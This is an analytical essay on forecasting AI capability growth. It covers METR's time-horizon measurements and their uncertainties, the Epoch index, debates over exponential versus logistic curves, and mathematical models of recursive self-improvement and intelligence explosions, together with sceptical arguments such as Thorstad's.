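The 40-hour figure is the least certain in the table. It comes from the updated chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models can finish tasks of about one working week and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable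 Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a similar doubling time, four months, for the chart before the update.

### The March correction and the 16-hour limit

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in step 4. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve through the same results crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

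The same analysis shows how fragile the newest estimates are. Opus 4.6 failed a few tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR counted those failures as passes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to allow for failures on easy tasks and could drop more steeply. Excluding tasks that are publicly available online reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thinks this mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, since Anthropic said it had not trained on the public ones.

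In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, researchers need to see it fail enough tasks. The January collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. If a model passes nearly all the long tasks, researchers can't tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

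These problems make it hard to rank two recent models, and METR (2026) has complained that many people overstate the measure's precision. They affect the long trend much less. The horizon grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, or between seven and eight doublings. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is off by one doubling, which takes a matter of months.

### Exponential, super-exponential or logistic

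In its original paper, METR fitted an exponential (a constant doubling time), a straight line and a hyperbola to the data up to March 2025. The exponential fitted the data much better than the other two. METR also rejected a logistic curve, because growth showed no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve is compatible with almost any ceiling.

METR's estimate of the doubling time falls from 196 days to 131 and then 89 as the period it covers becomes shorter and more recent. This could mean that growth is super-exponential, with doubling times that keep shrinking. But a single speed-up around 2024 would produce the same sequence, because the longer periods average slow early years with fast recent ones. The November update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, whereas continued shrinking should have brought it below 89. This is only weak evidence for a single speed-up,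 because the tasks have changed in the meantime.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the case for logistic growth. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading models, the latest being OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, fell on 6 June 2025. Models released around then had time horizons of about 100 minutes, so the curve must level off near 200 minutes.

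Ge and colleagues' analysis was out of date almost at once. Their data omitted Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR had published an estimate of 289 minutes in December 2025, and Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as their paper. Their curve had a far smaller average error than METR's exponential on the 15 models, but they measured errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. METR measured errors on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

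They also offer a model in which ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. The first curve passes its inflection point in November 2024, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the second in June 2026. In this account, progress looked exponential because reasoning began to improve quickly as gains from the underlying model were running out.

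The combined forecast stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then levels off. Starting from GPT-5, the seven-month trend gives a horizon of 7 to 12 hours for that date, depending on the set of tasks used. Mythos had already passed that range in May, so both forecasts were too low.

The failure of these fits doesn't refute the general argument. Kurzweil had long claimed that a chain of S-curves can add up to an exponential, but Ge and colleagues conclude that anyone who extrapolates METR's trend is counting on another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They present their model as a hypothesis that deserves attention and accept that continued exponential growth is plausible.

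### The Epoch index

Another measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. The rate was still about 15 points a year between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 thirteen months later (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

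The single score does not show how performance varies by field. Lee gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, below the 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that the pace has recently changed again. METR spent eleven weeks there with access to internal data and published a report in November, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. On an index of benchmarks that Anthropic uses, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks most of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

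The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the acceleration convincing, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he concedes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders must take much of the conclusion on trust.

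### Why the shape depends on the scale

A constant yearly gain in points on Epoch's index and exponential growth in METR's time horizon can describe the same progress. In METR's formula, the odds of success on a task of length t (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) are (h/t)^β. If β stays the same, every doubling of the horizon h multiplies the odds by the same factor. Epoch's index also comes from a statistical model, in which each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given item by a fixed factor. If a system's odds improve by the same factor every year, its index score therefore rises by a constant number of points while its time horizon grows exponentially.

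Nguyen and Fithian found direct evidence of this in METR's own data. They gave each AI system an ability score without converting it into human hours, and the rescaled scores almost coincided with the horizons on METR's logarithmic chart. They also found that the conversion into hours is uneven. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are ten-fold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that among tasks longer than those METR has tried, there could be another range where difficulty for AI barely rises with length, or one where it rises unusually fast. A bend in the chart would then reflect the tasks more than a change in AI's progress.

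*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives a simpler example. An Elo rating, the usual measure of strength in chess, is the logarithm of a more basic quantity that determines a player's odds of winning. A difference of 400 points gives the stronger player odds of ten to one. A chess program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow by a third every year. Both descriptions are correct, so it makes little sense to ask whether chess programs "really" improve linearly or exponentially.

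The choice of measure can even create a finite-time singularity. Suppose a system gets 10 percent of its tasks wrong, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a month.

| Month | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Average number of tasks per error | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | infinite |

The second row is a straight line and the third is a hyperbola, but both describe the same unremarkable improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the third row, since it could go to infinity if a system merely became fully reliable at the kind of tasks METR sets. That system might still learn slowly or lack originality, and another could be far more capable.

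Removing a singularity in this way requires a measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers. Taking logarithms can't do it, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. So a forecaster who sees the time horizon start to grow super-exponentially should first check whether the models are simply making fewer mistakes.

### Work that a program can't mark

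METR's method requires tasks with a clear pass or fail, which much human work doesn't have. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the horizons differ greatly in length. It has also found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test does.

METR's November update added some tasks of this kind. In one, AI systems had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects this weakness to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, which works best when a computer can check the answer immediately. A good choice of research topic is much harder to reward because it may take years to see whether the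 choice was good.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is large enough to make the trend misleading. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

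Four months is a short period, and people may hand over harder jobs as the systems improve, which would hold the success rate down. Still, this evidence comes from actual work and agrees with METR's own results on messy tasks. METR's curve can continue without a similar improvement in everything researchers do.

### How the forecasts have fared

People who expected AI to level off have a poor recent record, and so do many who expected slower progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on other questions) to predict future AI results. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also thought it unlikely that AI would score as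 highly as it did on a well-known set of mathematics problems.

The institute now runs a regular panel of experts. Its 2026 report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

Even specialists who measure AI progress have been too cautious in their forecasts. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave, on average, a 68 percent chance that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would exceed 16 hours and a 29 percent chance that it would exceed 32. If the reports of tasks lasting a working week are right, the horizon had passed both thresholds by November.

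Optimistic forecasts are harder to score. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described AI research speeding itself up until it produced superintelligence within a few years. Mowshowitz calculates from METR's findings at Anthropic that the world is several months ahead of that scenario, while Naam finds real-world task lengths falling further behind it. They use different measures, and the scenario made predictions about both.

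This record supports extrapolating METR's trend for a year or so, at least for tasks that a program can score. It gives much less support for extrapolating the trend over the following five years. Nagy and colleagues studied 62 technologies and found that forecasting errors grew the further ahead the forecasts looked, and here the rate itself is very uncertain. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach one month (about 167 working hours) in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, and in February 2028 if it doubled every 196 days.

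### What happens when the inputs stop multiplying

AI's measured performance has risen while AI companies have used rapidly growing amounts of computing power, money and labour. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), of Epoch, estimated that the computing power used to train the leading models had grown four- to five-fold a year since 2010. Comparing this growth with the Epoch index suggests that gaining 15 more points has recently required four to five times as much computing power, plus a year's worth of better methods. A steady rise in the index therefore requires exponential growth in the inputs to AI development.

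Such growth can't last. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had multiplied by 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that one would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, a single run in 2040 would cost about $88 trillion, roughly three quarters of the world's current annual output. Staff numbers face a similar limit. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and several thousand two years later. A company of 4,000 people that doubled every year would employ about four million after a decade.

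These limits do not imply a single date, because companies could slow their spending long before they ran out of money, or find ways to get more from each chip. In its report on Anthropic, METR said it had seen no evidence of a major obstacle in computing power, data or research methods over the next twelve months. It also said that it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

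METR has also tried to estimate how slower growth in computing power would affect time horizons. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that longer horizons come from more training and better algorithms, and that finding those algorithms takes experiments that need computing power. Since horizons and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that the growth rate of horizons must be proportional to that of computing power. If computing power went from growing 4.5-fold a year to growing 2.1-fold, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, time horizons would take twice as long to double. When they applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its own computing power, in which growth slows, a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability arrived seven years later than it would if the past trend continued.

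This is probably the best quantitative version of Smil's objection as it applies to AI, since it gives a reason for the curve to bend and a rough estimate of how much. But recent evidence counts against strict proportionality. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so something else can raise the rate of progress. The model also rests on the assumption that AI systems will not take over enough of the research to make up for the missing computing power.

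## What growth curve a self-improvement loop would produce

If AI systems took over AI research, they could keep improving their own software even with a fixed number of chips. The shape of the growth curve would depend on whether their research ability grew faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements, and on how long each round of improvement took.

### From research effort to a growth curve

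Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. The first two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

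Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.125 and so on, so infinitely many fit into eight months. If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers, the doubled workforce would need two months every time, and efficiency would grow exponentially.

The returns parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the slow case, each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, so r is log 2 ÷ log 3, or 0.63. In the fast case r is 1.71, and in the exponential case it is 1.

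Several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which is by Toby Ord of Oxford University, gives it as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI software.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.
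- λ (at most 1) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
- β (above 0) allows for ideas getting harder to find. The higher it is, the more each advance slows the next.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises, so technology can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones explained the steady growth of modern economies by the steady growth in the number of researchers. The growth rate of A stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so A must grow r = λ/β times as fast as L. If r is 2 and research labour doubles every two years, technology doubles every year.

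AI changes the model because the technology can then supply the labour:

1. Once AI does all the research, labour is computing power C multiplied by software efficiency A, so L = CA.
2. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).
3. If computing power is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, which we can call k. The equation becomes dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β.
4. Growth is faster than exponential if p is above 1. This happens exactly when λ is greater than β, and therefore when r is above 1.

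Some papers, including Ord's, use the letter r for the exponent p, while others use it for a different quantity. When one of these quantities equals 1, so does the other, but they generally differ otherwise. If λ is 1, an r of 2 in the second sense corresponds to a p of 1.5. An r of 0.5 corresponds to a p of 0, which gives linear growth, whereas a p of 0.5 gives quadratic growth. Readers comparing estimates therefore need to check which quantity each paper reports.

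The constant k determines how fast growth is, and p the shape of the curve. A company that bought more chips would raise k and shorten every doubling time by the same proportion, but the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one would stay the same.

This model describes a growing number of equally clever researchers, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But the model may overestimate growth, since it assumes that extra copies can do useful research without extra chips to test their ideas.

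### Three values of p

Under the equation dA/dt = kA^p, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year. The values of r are for λ = 1.

| p | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.07 years | 1.87 years | 13.9 years | 41.8 years | never |
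| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| 1.1 | 1.11 | 0.93 years | 0.54 years | 7.5 years | 11.2 years | 14.9 years |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.71 years | 16 days | 3.3 years | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |

When p is 0.9, each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last. Efficiency eventually grows like the tenth power of time, which is slower than any exponential but still increases without limit. When p is 1.5, software efficiency reaches a million times its starting level about a day before the formula goes to infinity.

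The curves for 0.9 and 1.1 are hard to tell apart at first. Three doublings take 3.2 years at 0.9 and 2.8 years at 1.1, and rough measurements could easily miss that five-month difference. But by the time the 1.1 curve reaches infinity, the 0.9 curve has grown only about 1,500-fold. Ord warns that if the true value is anywhere near the border, predicting the outcome from data will be extremely hard.

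### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Researchers built models of this kind long before economists took up the subject. The speed explosion, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, is the case p = 2. Ray Solomonoff's original version of the speed explosion is more elaborate.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years while human computer scientists did the work. Once artificial scientists matched the human ones in number, he expected it to halve every two years. He used two equations:

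dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the whole community of computer scientists, human and artificial, and x is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. The constant a is (ln 2)/4, which makes x double every four years as long as c stays at 1. Money buys more artificial scientists, who make computing cheaper, so the same money then buys even more of them.

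If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. Solomonoff calculated that c would then become infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Solving his equations exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long because falling prices make up for most of the cut.

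He didn't expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and he predicted only that the scientific community would grow at least 100-fold in about 11 years. He also acknowledged that computing costs would keep falling only with technologies nobody had yet discovered.

The model's main weakness is that it has no equivalent of β, so every scientist produces the same percentage improvement forever, whereas Moore's law has required more and more researchers to sustain it. In an afterthought to the article, Solomonoff argued that his model underestimated progress in one respect. The parts of one large machine could share everything, while two human scientists share only what they can put into words, so a machine with *n* times the capacity might be much more than *n* times as productive. In Jones's equation this would mean a λ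 above 1. Economists cap λ at 1 because of their experience with human researchers, and whether the cap applies to machines is an open question.

The roboticist Hans Moravec asked how little improvement an explosion would need. Suppose the first generation of computers takes a year to design its successor. If the *n*th generation is *n* times as fast as the first, the design times are 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If it is *n*² times as fast, the times are 1 year, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and they total less than 1.65 years, even though the tenth generation is only 23 percent faster than the ninth and later percentage gains are smaller. Ord points out that in Moravec's version of the argument, speed becomes infinite even if Moore's law is not exponential.

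### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. His main counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A, which rises by the same amount each time A doubles. The doublings get shorter, roughly in the pattern 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, but the sum of these times is infinite, so A is still finite at every date. The result is double exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential.

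This equation could describe a research community in which A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, in proportion to log A. Kurzweil preferred the same equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing". But in a continuous model, only a narrow range of equations produces faster than exponential growth without reaching infinity in a finite time, and a small amount of duplicated effort would move the model out of that range.

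Rising growth rates are not evidence that a quantity will become infinite at some finite time. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after, and the pattern continued, it would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than exponential growth, but the measure would still be finite at every date. The shrinking doubling times in METR's data are likewise not evidence that growth will become infinite.

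### Generation time

Ord's larger objection is to continuous equations, which assume that every improvement feeds back at once, whereas real feedback takes time. When a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps of a tenth of a second. A smooth curve describes such short steps well. But in AI research, one step may involve designing, training and testing a new model, which can take months.

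The generation time is the time it takes to go once around the loop. If it stays constant, a singularity is impossible, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period and each makes a finite improvement. For example, if A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each generation instead takes one unit of time and adds A² to A, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles each time, but A never becomes infinite.

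Ord proves that a singularity requires two things:

- The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- The improvements must add up to an unlimited total, though each can be smaller than the last.

Larger improvements can't compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord gives two extreme examples, which we can put into numbers by starting A at 1 and letting the first generation take a year. In the first, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years and multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no singularity. In the second, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to A, and there is a singularity.

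These examples also show that whether growth reaches a singularity is a poor measure of how fast or dangerous it would be. After four generations, or just over two years, A has 620 digits in the example without a singularity. In the example with a singularity, A has reached only about 3 and becomes infinite after roughly a century. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a literal singularity, but not by itself a reason to expect slow progress.

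Generation time and doubling time are different. A loop that takes one month and doubles A has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it. If each generation multiplies A by more than the last did, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same, so a shrinking doubling time doesn't show that a singularity is coming.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, which compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder further progress has become. In Jones's terms, this number is λ/β, or r, if every improvement in research ability is carried over to the next system. In practice, some improvements are lost in testing and deployment, which lowers the number. When the number is above 1, a small lead in capability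 grows from one development cycle to the next.

The lead can grow by at most a factor of the reproduction number in each cycle, however much research effort goes in. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the lead can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Faster growth would require a shorter cycle. Similarly, the nuclear reaction that Fermi controlled in 1942 was slow because delayed neutrons made its average generation time much longer.

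### What happens when the loop can't get any shorter

Suppose p is 1.5, each generation doubles A and the first generation takes a year. In the standard model, each generation then takes about 29 percent less time than the last. But suppose each generation must take at least a month, because developers still have to train and test each system.

| Generation | Length without a minimum | Length with a one-month minimum | A at the end | Months elapsed, with the minimum |
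|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 8.5 months | 4 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 4.2 months | 4.2 months | 16 | 30.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 months | 2.1 months | 64 | 35.8 |
| 8 | 1.06 months | 1.06 months | 256 | 38.4 |
| 9 | 0.75 months | 1 month | 512 | 39.4 |
| 10 | 0.53 months | 1 month | 1,024 | 40.4 |
| 20 | 12 hours | 1 month | 1,048,576 | 50.4 |

The minimum makes no difference for the first eight generations. It takes effect after about 38 months, and from then on A doubles every month, which is exponential growth. By month 41, when the formula would reach infinity without the minimum, A has grown only about a thousand-fold.

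This exponential growth is still extremely fast, at 4,096-fold a year. If the shortest possible loop took three months, growth would become exponential after five generations and settle at 16-fold a year. The minimum loop length therefore greatly affects the growth rate, but the standard model leaves it out.

The example also assumes that each generation keeps doubling A. If monthly generations multiplied A by ever larger factors, growth would remain faster than exponential, though still finite. If each generation added only a fixed amount to A, growth would become linear.

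Nobody knows how short the loop could become. Ord notes that different loops run at very different speeds. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades, while finding a better way to train a model might take months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds. But if the underlying model stays the same, better scaffolding can probably improve the system only to a limited extent, so the fastest loops are likely to run out of improvements first.

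The most obvious obstacle is the time it takes to train a leading model, which may be several months. Forethought argued in its 2025 report that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training runs. If a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could cut it to 20 days and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. If they could repeat this indefinitely, training times would approach zero. Forethought concluded that training would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

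Ord accepts that loops could become much shorter but thinks their length would reach some minimum. This seems likely because chips have a limited speed and some experiments take time to produce a result. A minimum length rules out endless acceleration, but it is compatible with the report's conclusion if "explosion" means a long period of acceleration.

### Four phases

If generation times shrink to a minimum and each generation improves AI by a constant proportion, Ord expects growth to pass through four phases:

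1. **Slow exponential.** People do the research, and the doubling time depends on how fast they work.
2. **Super-exponential.** AI systems take over more of the research and shorten the loop, so the growth rate rises.
3. **Fast exponential.** The loop can't get any shorter, and growth continues at a high but constant rate.
4. **Plateau.** Improvements run out, and the curve levels off.

The whole path is an S-curve, but its steep part is much steeper than the early data would suggest. A logistic curve fitted during the first phase would miss the acceleration, and a hyperbola fitted during the second would wrongly predict growth to infinity. The growth rate rises more and more slowly towards the end of the second phase, so no single simple formula describes the whole acceleration.

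The plateau could be below the highest possible level of intelligence. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have limits well below what physics allows. AI systems may also lack data about some subjects, especially knowledge that people never write down. The standard model can't represent such a ceiling, because its diminishing returns slow progress but never stop it.

In Burtsev's model, improvement gets harder as AI approaches a ceiling. The reproduction number can rise above 1 and later fall back below it, so a runaway can end before AI reaches the ceiling. A scientific breakthrough could raise the ceiling and start another runaway, producing several bursts of acceleration instead of one.

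### A large speed-up without a runaway

AI could greatly speed up research without setting off a runaway, in which progress keeps accelerating. When AI takes over a task, progress may jump to a faster pace because AI does the work of many more researchers. The size of the jump depends on how much labour AI adds, but whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on r.

Forethought estimated that the computing power needed to train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected this number to rise to many millions within a few years. It estimated that software efficiency doubles about every six months when people do the research, and guessed that full automation might shorten this to a month or two.

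Suppose automation cuts the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one, but r is only 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times as efficient in those ten months. After six doublings, at roughly 14 months, it is 64 times as efficient, compared with about five times if people had continued at the old pace. The next doubling takes six months, as it did before automation. The second year brings only about a four-fold gain.

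This is a "fizzle" by the usual definition, but the gain comes just when AI systems become good enough to do all AI research. A government or company that had prepared only for runaway growth could still be overwhelmed within a year.

In Burtsev's model, human-level AI would arrive in 24 years and superintelligence in 96 if there were no feedback. With feedback that always stays below the threshold for a runaway, they arrive in 21 and 74 years. With stronger feedback that passes the threshold for a while, they arrive in 13 and 25 years, although the runaway ends well before human-level AI and there is no obvious take-off at the time. His strongest feedback cuts the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months. Burtsev chose these values to compare mechanisms, so the dates aren't forecasts, but the results show that even weak feedback can have large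 effects over a long period.

Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to the summary of his July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He nevertheless ends his paper by warning that if AI made research ten times as fast and the shape of the curve stayed the same, every year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Exponential growth would still be exponential, but a doubling time of six months would shrink to about 18 days.

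### When an exponential is the right model

Exponential growth is a reasonable model while people do most of the research and the inputs grow at a steady rate. In Jones's equation, technology then grows r times as fast as research labour, so growth can stay exponential even as ideas get harder to find.

Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, the standard model produces exponential growth only if r equals exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. Exponential growth could also arise in at least two other ways. One is for generations to have a minimum length and each bring a proportional gain, as in Ord's third phase. The other is for governments to control the pace. Forethought suggests that they might restrict AI research when progress seems too fast and relax the rules when it seems too slow, much as they did with social contact during the COVID pandemic. This might keep growth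 close to exponential.

An exponential is the wrong model while AI does a growing share of the research or the loop gets shorter. A hyperbola may fit better for a time, and capability can grow a lot even if that time is short. In the worked example with a one-month minimum, the hyperbola was accurate for just over three years, during which AI became 256 times as efficient. An exponential is also wrong near a ceiling, and when r is below 1 and the inputs have stopped growing, because each doubling then takes longer than the last.

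We can't tell from past growth which of these conditions will hold. A measured r above 1 is evidence that acceleration could continue, but returns may fall as AI improves, and a singularity depends on the entire future course of the curve. Ord therefore recommends looking at how returns are changing and how much shorter the loop could get. He also suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the long training runs that are likely to limit how short a generation can be.

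## Whether the loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration

If machines took over AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed, progress would keep accelerating only while r was above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubled software efficiency. No fully automated laboratory exists yet in which to measure r, so sceptics and believers both argue from the record of research by people. In that record, ideas plainly get harder to find, but the two sides disagree about how quickly, and about whether machines would meet further obstacles.

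### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the growth assumption, that machine intelligence would then grow exponentially or faster until it was orders of magnitude above ours. He gives five reasons to think that defenders of this assumption haven't supported it.

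He first argues that growth of this kind is so unusual that we should give it a low probability until somebody produces strong evidence, and that showing it is physically possible is not enough. That burden of proof seems fair for the claim as he states it. Someone who expects only a few years of acceleration has less to prove, though even that could be more than governments are ready for.

Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop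 yields slowed by 15 percent, so each dollar bought roughly half as much growth. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them, though he allows that machines would master a growing body of knowledge more easily than people do.

His third reason is bottlenecks. If a process has ten equal steps and nine become instantaneous, the whole process is only ten times as fast. This is a good argument against endless acceleration, but research at ten times today's speed would be an enormous change.

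He also points to physical constraints. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, circuits overheat, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits apply mostly to hardware. A loop that improves software on existing chips doesn't need smaller transistors, although physics must limit what a fixed stock of chips can do.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance rose linearly at best. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but he doubts anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

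This last argument depends heavily on the scale, since chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially, and the following year METR published its time horizons, which had grown that way. They may not measure intelligence either, but they show that whether progress looks exponential depends on the measure.

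### Falling productivity in the chip industry

The standard measurements of this decline come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. They compared research effort with the resulting growth and found falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. Their most famous case is Moore's law. According to Thorstad, chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up with Moore's law only by spending vastly more on it.

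Even after an 18-fold fall in research productivity, the feedback loop has an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while the effort needed to keep them doubling rose 18-fold, or a little more than four doublings. Dividing 21 by a little more than four gives about 5.

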